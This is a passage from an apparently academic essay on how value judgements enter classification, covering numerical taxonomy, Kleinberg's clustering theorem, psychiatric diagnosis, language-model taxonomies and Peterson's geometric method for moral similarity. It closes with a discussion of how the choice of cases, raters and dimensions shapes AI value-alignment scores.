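The simple matching coefficient is the proportion of characters on which two organisms agree. The Jaccard index ignores characters that both organisms lack.

| Pair | Both have | Only one has | Both lack | Simple matching | Jaccard |
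|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0.75 | 0 |
| A and C | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.625 | 0.4 |
| B and C | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0.375 | 0 |

A is more similar to B by simple matching but more similar to C by the Jaccard index, even though both measures weight every character equally.

Neither formula is right for every character. Fleas and silverfish both lack wings, but fleas descend from winged insects and the ancestors of silverfish never had wings, so the shared absence is a poor reason to group them. For other characters, an absence may be informative. A taxonomist could decide case by case if she knew how the organisms had evolved, but under this method she considers evolution only later.

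The Jaccard index also depends on how she words the characters. If she records "wingless" instead of "winged", a 1 becomes a 0. Reversing the first two characters turns A into 00000000, so its Jaccard similarity to B and C drops to zero. The simple matching results don't change.

The fifth step involves further choices. Suppose she groups organisms whose similarity, measured by simple matching, is at least 0.6. A and B form a group. C joins them if she uses its similarity to the nearest member, A, which is 0.625, but not if she uses its average similarity to A and B, which is 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.8, all three stay separate. Evolving Thoughts' *Similarity* (2010), a blog post on the history of the method, reports that bacteriologists tended to choose a cut-off of 70%, while other biologists chose 90%, 95% or 99%.

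### More characters as a way to reach agreement

According to Sterner, Sokal and Sneath answered the charge that their choice of characters was arbitrary by treating characters as a sample from a much larger population of traits in the genome. As a taxonomist records more characters, the measured similarity of two organisms should stabilize, whichever characters she starts with, just as a pollster's estimate stabilizes as she questions more people.

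Estimating similarity from a sample of traits works only if there is a definite population of traits to sample. If every possible class of organisms counts as a trait, any two organisms match on exactly half of them, by the ugly duckling theorem. Simple matching would then approach 0.5 for every pair as more traits were sampled. Restricting the population to inherited traits avoids this problem, and biologists can now compare whole genomes position by position. But taxonomists in the 1960s mostly recorded traits they could see and had words for, which gave them a convenience sample rather than a random one.

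The results didn't settle as Sokal and Sneath had hoped. According to Evolving Thoughts, the method produced far too many classifications, because the groups changed when the principal components did. These components are combined variables that summarise many measurements.

Equal weighting closes one of the five points where value judgements can enter, but only after someone has listed the characters, since listing more features of the skull gives the skull more influence. It left the other four open. The values involved were mostly epistemic, because taxonomists wanted stable groups that summarised many observations and had no political stake in measures such as the Jaccard index.

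### Classification by ancestry

The main rival to numerical taxonomy was cladistics, which the German entomologist Willi Hennig set out in 1950. Cladists group organisms by how recently they shared an ancestor. A shared trait is evidence for a group only if it first appeared in ancestors unique to that group. Crocodiles and lizards both have scales and walk on four legs, but they inherited these traits from an ancestor they share with pigeons, so the traits don't show which two of the three are most closely related. Crocodiles and pigeons both have four-chambered hearts, which lizards lack. This is one of many signs that crocodiles are more closely related to pigeons than to lizards, although they look more like lizards.

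Cladistics, which groups organisms by ancestry, largely displaced classification by overall similarity. Overall similarity mixes traits inherited from a common ancestor with traits that evolved separately, such as the streamlined bodies of dolphins and tuna. Claims about ancestry can also be tested. If a tree drawn from bones disagrees with one drawn from DNA, at least one of them is wrong, and more data may show which, whereas two measures of overall similarity can disagree without either being wrong. Biologists kept many of Sokal and Sneath's techniques, however, and still use measures of overall similarity to compare genes.

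Ancestry is a neutral basis for classification in the sense that a crocodile has the same relatives whatever anyone's interests are. It also largely settles which traits to compare and how much weight to give them, because a trait counts to the extent that it is evidence of descent. But someone still has to decide to classify by ancestry instead of by habitat or anatomy. Most biologists have an epistemic reason for choosing ancestry, which is that common descent explains why so many traits occur together. A fisheries manager could accept the whole evolutionary tree and still group dolphins with tuna.

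The tree shows which branches are closest but not which of them are species, and Conix's work on splitting shows how much can depend on that cut-off. Bacteria also pass genes to unrelated bacteria, so different genes have different family trees. Even when ancestry is clear, classifications don't always follow it. Genetic comparisons place *Shigella*, which causes dysentery, inside the species *E. coli*, but microbiologists have kept the separate name largely because of a non-epistemic value, its usefulness to doctors.

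### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Even if everyone agreed on the distances, taxonomists would still need a rule for turning them into groups. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proposed in 2002 that such a rule should have three properties:

- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the groups. Switching from centimetres to inches, for example, makes no difference.
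- Richness: every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances.
- Consistency: the groups stay the same if members of the same group move closer together and members of different groups move farther apart.

He proved that no rule has all three. The simplest version of the proof uses only the two most extreme groupings:

1. By richness, some set of distances puts everything in one group. Let a be the smallest of those distances. If we reduce every distance to a, the members only move closer together, so by consistency they still form one group.
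2. By richness, another set of distances leaves everything separate. Let b be the largest of those distances. If we increase every distance to b, the things only move farther apart, so by consistency they stay separate.
3. Multiplying every distance in the first case by b/a gives the second case. By scale invariance, the groups should be the same, but everything is together in the first case and separate in the second.

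Kleinberg's full proof applies even if a taxonomist never wants either extreme. It shows that a rule with scale invariance and consistency can never produce both a grouping and a finer version of it. If some distances lead the rule to sort four fish into two pairs, no distances can lead it to keep one pair and split the other. This limit matters because taxonomists often disagree about whether to split a group.

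A method can have any two of the properties. Kleinberg shows this with single linkage, which joins the two closest things, then the next closest pair, and so on. Which property it lacks depends on when the taxonomist stops joining.

| When to stop | Property lost |
|---|---|
| At a fixed number of groups | Richness |
| At a fixed distance | Scale invariance |
| At a fixed fraction of the largest distance | Consistency |

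For the last case, suppose the rule joins things that are no farther apart than 0.6 of the largest distance. If A is 3 from both B and C, and B is 5 from C, the limit is 3. A joins both B and C, so all three form one group. If B and C move to 4 apart, the limit falls to 2.4 and the group breaks up, even though B and C have become more alike and the other distances have not changed.

### Ackerman and Ben-David's reply

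Ackerman and Ben-David argue in *Measures of Clustering Quality* that the contradiction comes mainly from how Kleinberg stated the problem. If the members of each group move closer together and the groups move apart, the grouping shouldn't get worse, but a different grouping may improve even more. For example, six groups might end up as three widely separated pairs, which three groups would describe better. Kleinberg's consistency condition forbids a rule from switching to those three groups.

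They therefore score groupings instead of demanding a single answer. Their version of consistency says only that changes of this kind must not lower a grouping's score. They prove that this is compatible with scale invariance and richness, and give several scores that satisfy all three. These include the following two, where lower is better in each case:

- Relative margin takes one representative from each group, then divides each other thing's distance to the nearest representative by its distance to the second nearest, and averages the results. It uses the representatives that give the lowest average.
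- Weakest link finds the largest step needed to move between members of the same group, and divides it by the shortest distance between two groups.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that the theorem makes clustering incoherent, but the scores can disagree. Suppose eight fossil shells measure 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Lower scores are better on both measures. Weakest link gives 0.5 for separating the shell at 8 from the rest and 2 for dividing the shells into two sets of four. Relative margin gives 0.40 and 0.38, slightly favouring the two sets of four. A taxonomist has to decide whether she wants compact groups or unbroken chains, because the axioms permit either.

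Another approach is to produce a tree instead of a single set of groups. A tree can show a large group and the smaller groups inside it, so nobody has to choose between them. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* that tree-building methods can satisfy close counterparts of Kleinberg's three properties. Uncountably many methods qualify, and no single one includes all the groups that the others find. Any finite number of them agree on groups that are far enough apart, so the choice of method matters most for groups that are less clearly separated.

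Biologists already arrange species in trees, so this result suits them. But Kuroda and colleagues point out that cutting the tree to get a single list of groups brings Kleinberg's problem back, and a law that protects species needs such a list. Kleinberg's theorem isn't about morality, and a biologist who wants stable predictions can choose a cut for epistemic reasons. But the theorem shows that three reasonable formal standards aren't enough to keep value judgements out at the last entry point.

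### DSM-III and neutrality between theories

Psychiatrists can't use ancestry to classify disorders, because disorders don't descend from one another. In the 1970s, psychoanalysts blamed disorders on unconscious conflict, others blamed biology, and two psychiatrists often gave the same patient different diagnoses. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association published the third edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-III. Robert Spitzer, who led the work, wanted clinicians to be able to use it whatever theory they held, so the manual defined most disorders by lists of symptoms rather than by cause.

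To be diagnosed with major depression, a patient needed a low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure, together with at least four of eight symptoms for two weeks or more. The eight included poor sleep, fatigue, guilt and thoughts of death. Each had equal weight, so two patients could both qualify without sharing any of the eight, if one had the first four and the other had the last four.

With the lists, every clinician used the same weights, formula and cut-off. This uniformity, which Douglas calls procedural objectivity, made diagnoses easier to compare, but the committee had still chosen the numbers.

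A taxonomy that is neutral between theories can still depend on values. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of disorders. Spitzer argued that a mental disorder must regularly cause distress or impair a person's social functioning, and that homosexuality by itself does neither. DSM-III then used distress and disability in its general definition of mental disorder. Someone has to judge which kinds of functioning matter before applying this definition, so non-epistemic values could still affect the choice of items, the first entry point.

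### Boorse's value-free account of disease

The American philosopher Christopher Boorse thought biology could determine what belongs on the list. In the 1970s he proposed a definition of disease that makes no mention of distress or of what anyone wants. It has three parts:

- A reference class is a group of organisms with the same basic design, such as people of the same sex and a similar age.
- The normal function of a part or process is what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction in members of that class.
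- A disease is an internal condition that reduces some function below its typical level of efficiency.

Boorse's account of disease amounts to a measure of how far someone's body falls short of what is typical for their reference class in its contributions to survival and reproduction. Boorse accepted that values determine whether a disease is worth treating, but thought that was a separate question. For example, a botanist can say that a plant has a disease without caring whether it lives.

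The most serious problem is choosing the reference class, the group a person is compared with. Kidneys usually filter blood more slowly as people age, so the same rate could be normal at eighty and a sign of disease at twenty-five. The philosopher Elselijn Kingma objects that Boorse gives no value-free reason for comparing people by age and sex instead of in other ways. A damaged liver may be typical among heavy drinkers, but we reject that comparison because we already think the damage is a disease.

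Boorse can reply that age and sex reflect differences in biological design while heavy drinking doesn't. That is reasonable for drinking but less clear for old age, where a doctor may want to treat typical decline. He also needs to say how far below average a function must fall, and he accepted that any exact line is arbitrary. His definition therefore settles which respects to compare, but not the comparison group or the cut-off. Boorse thought these choices required no non-epistemic values, while Kingma doubts that he can justify his reference classes without them.

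### Wakefield's harmful dysfunction

Jerome Wakefield, an American scholar of social work and psychiatry, argued in 1992 that Boorse had described only half of the concept of disorder. He defined a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. A dysfunction, in his account, occurs when an internal mechanism fails to do what it evolved to do. He considered this a factual matter, but held that whether the result is harmful depends on the values of the person's culture.

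Each half of the definition excludes some cases. A person with two fused toes may have a dysfunction, but it does no harm, so it isn't a disorder. An adult who can't read because nobody taught her suffers harm in a literate society, but nothing inside her has failed. Intense grief after a death is painful, but it may be a healthy response.

Wakefield's definition explains why people can agree on all the biology and still disagree about whether a condition is a disorder. Two conditions can also be similar as dysfunctions but not as disorders. The definition's weak point is its factual half, since nobody knows in much detail what our moods or habits of attention evolved to do. A psychiatrist who can't establish this may fall back on her sense of what is normal, which could bring values into the half that was meant to exclude them. Wakefield openly leaves a non-epistemic value in the choice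 of items, and keeping it separate from the biology lets people see what they disagree about.

### HiTOP and symptoms that occur together

Other researchers have tried to group symptoms statistically instead of by committee. A consortium of specialists in such methods developed the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology, or HiTOP. *New diagnosis in psychiatry* explains that the consortium looks for symptoms and behaviours that tend to occur in the same people.

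Suppose researchers ask several thousand people about low mood, loss of interest, sleeplessness, repeated hand-washing and repeated checking of locks. People who report one of the first three often report the other two, and people who wash repeatedly often check repeatedly. Factor analysis, a standard statistical method, summarises the five answers with two scores, one for each group of symptoms. It also estimates how strongly each symptom is related to each score. If the two scores tend to rise together, a broader dimension can summarise both.

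HiTOP has more than 100 narrow dimensions, such as insomnia and suspiciousness. It groups these into larger subfactors and six broad spectra, with a general factor at the top for features common to all the conditions. The consortium drew on many earlier studies of how symptoms vary together, and other researchers have tested parts of the system against genetics, the course of illness and response to treatment.

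HiTOP avoids two value judgements that DSM-III had left to a committee, which were how to set the weights and where to put the cut-off. It derives the weights from data and has no cut-off, because each dimension runs from normal to abnormal. But people who have to act on the results still need a cut-off. *New Developments in Psychiatric Classification* notes that health systems in much of the world tie funding to the diagnostic codes of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). A HiTOP working group has made a tool that matches its dimensions to those codes. The same review finds no conclusive evidence so far that using HiTOP in the clinic improves outcomes.

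Researchers also make several choices before the statistics, including which questions to ask. If nobody asks about checking locks, the analysis can't find a dimension for it, and asking about it in ten different ways makes the dimension more prominent. *Hierarchical taxonomy of psychopathology and personalized mental health treatment selection* reports that studies of treatment rarely measured the full range of symptoms at once. Many used measures of whole syndromes from DSM or ICD, the systems HiTOP is meant to improve on. Even questionnaires about depression differed in how much they emphasised emotional, cognitive or physical symptoms.

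Researchers can use data to correct some of these choices. The consortium has revised its first model in response to new evidence, and other researchers continue to test it. In 2026, *Psychometric properties of hierarchical psychiatric symptoms on the general population* analysed the individual questions from several questionnaires together. The analysis regrouped the questions instead of just reproducing the questionnaires. With twelve factors, melancholy and detachment each appeared across more than one questionnaire, while a single questionnaire about obsessions and compulsions split into checking and washing, in line with its own subscales. The hierarchy only partly matched HiTOP, and broad and narrow factors appeared at the same level.

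Researchers also have to choose how many factors to use, which means weighing two epistemic values, accuracy and simplicity, against each other. *Modeling psychopathology in high-dimensional vector space* disputes HiTOP's balance between the two, arguing that HiTOP shares some problems with the categories it replaces because it still reduces many features to a few dimensions.

Choosing what to count as a symptom does require a value judgement. *The broad structure of psychopathology in the All of Us Research Program* describes HiTOP as built partly from "maladaptive traits", and someone must judge that a trait is maladaptive before measuring it as one. If psychiatrists in 1970 had put questions about homosexuality on their questionnaires, factor analysis would have placed the answers somewhere in the hierarchy, and the correlations couldn't have shown that the questions didn't belong there.

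### Taxonomies from language models

Language models seem to offer a way to classify things without a questionnaire or a list of traits, since a researcher can give a model thousands of documents and ask for categories. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto et al., 2026) compared model-generated taxonomies with eight that software researchers had built by hand, on subjects such as errors in computer-written code. Manual classification is slow; one team had spent 328 hours sorting 687 errors into two taxonomies.

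They tested two methods with five language models:

- In TnT-LLM, a model summarises every document, proposes categories, and revises them as it reads more batches.
- In CLIMB, a program converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then groups nearby documents, and a model names the groups and arranges them in a hierarchy.

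A panel of models scored the taxonomies from 1 to 5 on twelve criteria, such as clarity and lack of overlap. On average, TnT-LLM scored almost the same as the human experts, but CLIMB scored about one point lower. CLIMB did well where a document's wording revealed its category, but worse where the category depended on inferring a hidden cause, because failures with the same cause can produce very different error messages. Novices make a similar mistake when they sort physics problems by surface features.

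The number of categories also depended on the model. Nakashima and colleagues told every model how many categories the experts had used. With TnT-LLM, GPT-5.2 still produced 1.9 times as many on average, while Gemini-3-Pro produced 0.97 times as many. Most models recovered a large share of the experts' categories, but this measure doesn't penalise extra ones. On one dataset, TnT-LLM matched 96% of the experts' categories partly by producing more than three times as many.

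People also decided which models were fit to judge. In a first test, two human evaluators agreed with each other at 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers kept the three models that agreed with the evaluators about as well, and dropped Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which agreed with them much less. This is a sensible check, but it means the judges agree with each other partly because of how people chose them.

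Small changes to a prompt can have much larger effects than a change of model. *LLMTaxo* (2025) sorted factual claims from social media with and without a seed taxonomy, a short list of starting categories. On one dataset, GPT-4o mini produced 1,668 broad topics without the seed and 8 with it. Another model, Zephyr, produced 1,046 without it and 124 with it. The person who wrote the seed therefore had more influence on the number of broad topics than the claims did.

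Prompts don't always matter so much. *FoodTaxo* (2025) used language models to add missing entries to existing taxonomies, where most of the structure is already in place. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt always helped, though not always by a statistically significant amount, and automatically tuning the wording made no significant difference. The models were competitive with earlier methods on three of five taxonomies and did poorly on the largest.

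Neither kind of project by itself removes any of the points where values can enter. In Nakashima and colleagues' tests, people chose the documents, stated the taxonomy's purpose in the prompt and fixed the number of categories in advance. The respects of comparison and their weights were inside the models, where a reader can't inspect them as she could Sokal and Sneath's list of characters. The purposes here were mainly epistemic, since the researchers wanted to understand software faults. Someone who used the same methods to sort welfare claims or psychiatric symptoms would also have to choose which experts' taxonomy to treat as correct, and those experts' moral views could affect the result.

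## Similarity between moral cases

Anyone who sorts welfare claims has to decide which are alike in the ways that matter morally. Judges do the same kind of thing when they compare a new dispute with earlier rulings, and so does anyone who follows Aristotle's advice to treat like cases alike. Martin Peterson, a philosopher at Texas A&M University, has proposed a way to measure moral similarity and use the measurements to work out what people ought to do.

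### Peterson's geometric method

Peterson developed the method for the ethics of technology, where he recognises five principles. Each gives a condition that an option must meet to be morally right when the principle applies.

- Cost–benefit: no alternative offers a larger surplus of benefits over costs for the people affected.
- Precaution: someone takes reasonable measures against uncertain but non-negligible threats.
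- Sustainability: the option doesn't lead to significant long-term depletion of natural, social or economic resources.
- Autonomy: it doesn't reduce the independence, self-government or freedom of the people affected.
- Fairness: it doesn't lead to unfair inequalities among them.

The difficulty is knowing which principle applies to a new case. Peterson (2017), in *Moralens geometri* (Swedish for "the geometry of morality"), proposes four steps:

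1. Describe some cases in short texts, and ask people how similar each pair is "from a moral point of view".
2. Turn the ratings into a map by multidimensional scaling, so that morally similar cases lie close together.
3. Mark the paradigm cases, in which hardly anyone doubts which principle applies.
4. Apply to every other case the principle of the nearest paradigm case.

The last step produces a Voronoi tessellation like the one Gärdenfors uses for ordinary concepts, with a region for each principle.

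Peterson asked 583 students to rate the similarity of pairs drawn from ten cases, on a scale from 0 (fully alike) to 7 (nothing in common). The most similar pair averaged 0.9 and the least similar 4.8. One case was the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, when managers launched a space shuttle despite several warnings of leaks. Since 89.5% of the students chose the precautionary principle for this case, Peterson thinks it could serve as a paradigm case.

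The averages don't quite form a metric. Cases 5 and 7 are 0.9 apart and cases 5 and 8 are 2.5 apart, so by the triangle inequality cases 7 and 8 should be at most 3.4 apart, but their average is 4.4. No map can reproduce all three distances. This may only be noise, because only 30 to 52 students rated each pair.

The choice of paradigm cases makes more difference. Peterson says a researcher can either pick them in advance or wait for the results and use, for each principle, the average position of all the cases to which most people applied it. When he used averages, the students' choices matched the regions with only two exceptions, but he had calculated the centres of the regions from those same choices, which makes the match less impressive. When he picked the paradigm cases in advance, the precautionary principle had two of them, and one ordinary case fell under either precaution or cost–benefit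 depending on which of the two he used.

Peterson acknowledges that claims about moral similarity are a kind of value judgement, and he invites anyone who disagrees with his students to read the cases and compare them for themselves. So he has people compare cases to find out what they value, not to measure moral similarity without value judgements.

### Doing without a utility function

AI designers often specify a system's goals with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how good it is. The designer of a self-driving car might have to decide in advance how much worse it is to injure a pedestrian than a passenger, and how long a delay is worth accepting to avoid a small risk of either. In 2019 Peterson argued that his method could align AI with human values without designers having to specify such a function in advance. The system would apply the principle of the nearest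 paradigm case, and nobody would have to settle which ethical theory is correct. He leaves open whether some utility function would give the same advice as his method.

This is true, but the map selects only a principle, and the system must still choose an action. If the nearest paradigm case falls under cost–benefit, the system has to compare benefits with costs, and someone has to supply much of what the utility function would have contained. If it falls under fairness, the system has to tell unfair inequalities from fair ones. In her review of Peterson's book *The Ethics of Technology*, Shrader-Frechette (2017) complains that words such as "reasonable", "significant" and "unfair" could lead different people to contradictory actions.

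### "Similar with respect to what?"

Shrader-Frechette's main objection, which comes from Goodman, is that nobody can say how similar two things are until they know in what respect to compare them. Peterson never told his raters which respect to use. One of them might compare two cases by how catastrophic the consequences could be, and another by how fairly the risks are distributed. Averaging their ratings would then combine answers to different questions, and Shrader-Frechette says that Peterson would have a common label but "no common concept".

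She also thinks his case descriptions, which are 100 to 200 words long, can decide the result. The greenhouse gas description raises only sustainability issues, so most people unsurprisingly chose the sustainability principle. If it had mentioned that poor countries have caused the least warming and will suffer the most from it, more people might have chosen fairness. This is a strong objection, because the raters compare texts, and whoever writes those texts has already selected the morally relevant facts.

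Her third complaint is about conflicts between principles. Peterson holds that when principles clash, every option is somewhat wrong, and that the agent may choose among them at random as long as each principle gets due weight. Shrader-Frechette replies that a fossil-fuel company's appeal to its own costs and benefits doesn't make it somewhat wrong to halt climate change. Someone first has to assess whether the company's appeal has merit, and a map of opinions doesn't help with that.

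Lokhorst (2018), in a review titled *Martin Peterson*, again asks in which respects cases should be compared, and offers more than a hundred virtues, such as acceptance and zeal, as possible answers. He also asks why there should be five principles, and why these five. Four or six would divide the map just as well. He is right that the geometry can't settle this. The nearest-case rule assigns every case to some principle, so if Peterson deleted the fairness principle, its cases would go to the nearest remaining principles.

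Peterson replied in 2018 that his critics were unfamiliar with multidimensional scaling. Researchers who use it often don't tell people in which respects to compare things, so that they can discover from the ratings which ones people used. He also doubts that people could accurately compare cases along moral dimensions chosen for them. This is a fair defence of the technique, since psychologists have mapped colours in the same way. But people with normal sight perceive colours much alike, and it isn't obvious that people share a sense of moral similarity.

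### The 2020 study

Verheyen and Peterson (2020), in *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?*, tested whether they do. They surveyed 475 students in a compulsory engineering ethics course at Texas A&M and kept 392, after removing those who failed an attention check, didn't understand the instructions or admitted making too little effort. Each student rated the similarity of all 45 pairs of ten cases on a seven-point scale, and was told to ignore accidental factual, physical or historical similarities. Each also chose one of the five principles, or none, for every case. The 173 students in Survey A chose principles first, while the 219 in Survey B rated similarity before seeing the principles.

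Verheyen and Peterson selected two cases to illustrate each principle and took care that the two had little in common on the surface. The table gives the share of students who chose the intended principle.

| Case | Intended principle | Survey A | Survey B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design improvements in cars | Cost–benefit | 58% | 68% |
| Cost of CO₂ emissions | Cost–benefit | 46% | 55% |
| *Challenger* disaster | Precaution | 86% | 82% |
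| Whether trichloroethylene causes cancer | Precaution | 86% | 79% |
| Ten Mile Creek Basin | Sustainability | 75% | 76% |
| Biodiesel in transport | Sustainability | 73% | 76% |
| Internet censorship in China | Autonomy | 83% | 81% |
| Fracking in Denton | Autonomy | 69% | 78% |
| Broadband in North Dakota | Fairness | 65% | 66% |
| SpaceX launchpad in Boca Chica | Fairness | 62% | 59% |

The intended principle was the most popular choice for every case. When Verheyen and Peterson averaged the similarity ratings and mapped them in three dimensions, the two cases for each principle lay close together in both surveys. The students in Survey B hadn't yet seen a list of principles, so they can't have copied this pattern from one. The misfit was 0.088 in both surveys, compared with an average of 0.140 for random numbers and a cut-off of 0.092. This was low enough to pass two statistical tests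 for structure, one of them narrowly. A two-dimensional map didn't separate the autonomy cases from the fairness cases.

Verheyen and Peterson put the reliability of the averaged ratings at .99 and take this as evidence against Shrader-Frechette. But the ratings of any two students correlated at only .29 on average in Survey A and .23 in Survey B. These figures are compatible, as a standard formula for the reliability of an average shows. If n people's ratings have an average correlation of r, then

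reliability = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

With 173 people and a correlation of .29, the formula gives .986, and with 219 people and a correlation of .23, it gives .985. We should therefore expect a reliability of .99 from a large group whose members agree only weakly. Verheyen and Peterson point out that reliability stays at .97 in half the sample, which the formula also predicts. Reliability this high means that another class of similar size, drawn from the same students, would produce nearly the same average, just as two large polls of a divided country give nearly the same percentages.

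The correlation is weak, but if the students had used completely unrelated ideas of moral similarity, the reliability would have been close to zero. Verheyen and Peterson also fitted each student's own weights to the dimensions of the shared map, and found nobody whose weights were near zero. Shrader-Frechette was therefore wrong if she meant that the ratings have no common basis, but right that individuals differ a great deal.

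On average, about 70% of the students chose the intended principle for a given case. Only about 9% matched all ten cases to the intended principles, but if their answers to different cases were unrelated, the figure would have been even lower, at 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Kappa is a better measure of agreement. It is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, and it was .44 in Survey A and .47 in Survey B. Students who chose unintended principles tended to fit the shared map less well, with correlations between .26 and .35.

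The method is less reliable with fewer raters. When Verheyen and Peterson drew random samples of 20 students, between 30% and 50% of the maps failed at least one of the two tests for structure. With 80 students, between 1% and 14% did. A hospital or company that asked a small ethics committee to compare cases could easily end up with a meaningless map.

### One paradigm case is not enough

Verheyen and Peterson made 32 maps, one for each way of keeping only one of the two cases per principle. Most failed the test for structure, so the researchers infer that the structure in the full map is mostly local. The students' averages show that the two precautionary cases belong together, but show much less about how far precaution is from fairness.

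The failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test had little chance of finding structure. Five cases give only ten distances, and a three-dimensional map of them has nine adjustable numbers, so even scrambled ratings will usually fit. But the full maps support the same conclusion, because they reproduce small differences between cases better than large ones. The nearest-case rule should therefore work well for a new case that closely resembles a paradigm, and less well for one far from all of them.

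According to Ohnesorge, when scientists have successfully quantified something, such as temperature, the distances stay stable in controlled conditions and different instruments agree on them. Moral similarity meets part of this standard. The order of the two tasks made no visible difference, and Verheyen and Peterson got much the same map when they replaced the similarity ratings with counts of how often students gave two cases the same principle. Students rated cases as less alike if they seldom gave them the same principle. The two maps were alike in their overall layout as well as in their pairs, which suggests that the larger distances carry some information too.

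Using several paradigm cases for each principle has the advantage of letting a principle apply by degrees. With two paradigm cases for each of five principles, there are 32 ways to pick one case per principle. If a new case is nearest to the precautionary paradigm in 24 of them, the precautionary principle applies to degree 0.75. Verheyen and Peterson think the *Challenger* case would become a borderline case of this sort if its description included the cost of postponing the launch.

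### What the ratings already contain

A student can't ignore accidental similarities without deciding which ones are accidental, and in these cases that is a moral question. The fracking and launchpad cases both concern an industry operating near a Texas community. Someone who thinks local people should control what happens around them may see this similarity as all that matters morally, while someone else may see it as a coincidence.

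The ratings also include the weight given to each moral duty. In W. D. Ross's theory of ethics, several duties can apply at once, and the agent has to balance them to work out what to do. Verheyen and Peterson say that their model doesn't capture this balancing, because similarity judgements describe the situation after the balancing has happened. A designer therefore doesn't have to state the weights, but nobody can see them separately from the rest of the rating.

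The close match between the map of similarity and the map of chosen principles therefore has two possible explanations. People may apply the same principle to cases because they find them alike, as Peterson's method assumes, or they may find cases alike because they have already judged, in their own terms, what matters in each. If the second explanation is right, no one can use the ratings to decide which principle to apply unless the raters have in effect already worked it out.

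Verheyen and Peterson say that getting from the map to advice requires a further premise, that people's similarity judgements are, on average, reasonably accurate. They therefore don't claim to derive an "ought" from an "is", but their argument depends mainly on this premise. Averaging removes errors that go in different directions but keeps the ones that most raters share. Suppose a researcher in a segregated town had asked white residents to compare turning a customer away for being drunk with turning one away for being black. Their average judgement might have been stable but badly wrong. A biologist can use DNA to check a judgement that dolphins are like tuna, but nobody can check a moral comparison without making another moral judgement.

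Other philosophers raise the same doubt about AI systems that learn from what people happen to prefer. Dale and Saad point out in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that some people are sociopaths and sadists. Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that philosophers increasingly question whether a machine aligned with human preferences is also aligned with human values.

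A more modest use of the map is to check whether people are consistent, and this doesn't depend on the premise. If legal experts rate two cases as alike but courts have decided them differently, the experts have a reason to reconsider the rulings. They may conclude that the rulings were right and their ratings were wrong.

### Scoring a machine against people

In *How to measure value alignment in AI*, Peterson and Gärdenfors apply this geometry to AI. They represent values and norms as regions of a similarity space, which lets them measure alignment by comparing an AI system's regions with people's. A small invented example, with two simpler scores than theirs, shows how the choice of cases, raters and dimensions can affect the result.

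A company asks some people and an AI system to rate four car features from 0 to 10 for how much danger and how much freedom are at stake.

| Case | People (danger, freedom) | System (danger, freedom) |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes with a known fault | 9, 2 | 9, 2 |
| Speed limiter that drivers can't switch off | 6, 7 | 7, 5 |
| Lock that stops drunk drivers | 8, 5 | 8, 4 |
| Cabin camera that is always on | 2, 9 | 3, 8 |

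The paradigm case for precaution is at (9, 1) and the one for autonomy is at (1, 9). By the city-block formula, people's ratings put the speed limiter 9 from the precaution case and 7 from the autonomy case, so autonomy applies. The system's ratings put it 6 from the precaution case and 10 from the autonomy case, so precaution applies. The two sets of ratings agree on the other three cases.

The first score is the share of cases in which people and the system get the same principle, here three out of four. The second is the average city-block distance between their ratings, which is (0 + 3 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1.5. *ValueCompass* (2024) uses this kind of distance to compare people's ratings of 56 values with those of language models.

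Now suppose the average for the speed limiter combines two different ratings. Half the raters don't own a car and give it (8, 5), while the other half own one and give it (4, 9). Everyone agrees about the other cases.

| Test | Same principle | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3 of 4 | 1.5 |
| Without the speed limiter | 3 of 3 | 1.0 |
| Only people without cars as raters | 4 of 4 | 1.0 |
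| Only car owners as raters | 3 of 4 | 2.5 |
| Danger as the only dimension | 4 of 4 | 0.5 |

The system's ratings are the same in every row. A company could report perfect agreement on principles by dropping the difficult case, asking people without cars or ignoring freedom, and could defend each choice as reasonable.

Research on language models shows that these choices matter. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) collected 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum and found that models match people closely when people largely agree with one another. A test of uncontroversial cases will therefore produce a high score. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for wrongfully convicted ones, while models largely rated the two as equally moral. The two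 descriptions differ by one word, so a model that compares wording will rate them as almost identical.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Moral Machine, a large online survey about accidents involving self-driving cars, in which countries fell into three major clusters based on their raters' preferences. Larger models agree closely with the overall average, but their judgements change with the language of the question. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of American adults and found that most models gave more weight to liberal concerns, and less to conservative ones, than Americans do on average. The paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from a single sample of people.

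Psychologists also disagree about the dimensions of moral judgement. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), some think that moral judgement depends only on perceived harm, while others recognise five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Studies often find several correlated dimensions, so a score that adds up all five concerns may count some disagreement more than once.

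A measure's results can even depend on how it treats missing answers. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares the values a model states with the ones its actions express, rating each of ten values as −1, 0 or 1. The distance is the sum of the differences divided by 20, the largest possible total. The formula gives a value the model never mentions a 0, the same rating as one it is neutral about. A model that acts against fairness without having mentioned it therefore gets a smaller distance than one that endorsed fairness first. That makes sense for measuring hypocrisy, but not for measuring how fair the model is.

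### Why comparing cases might still be better

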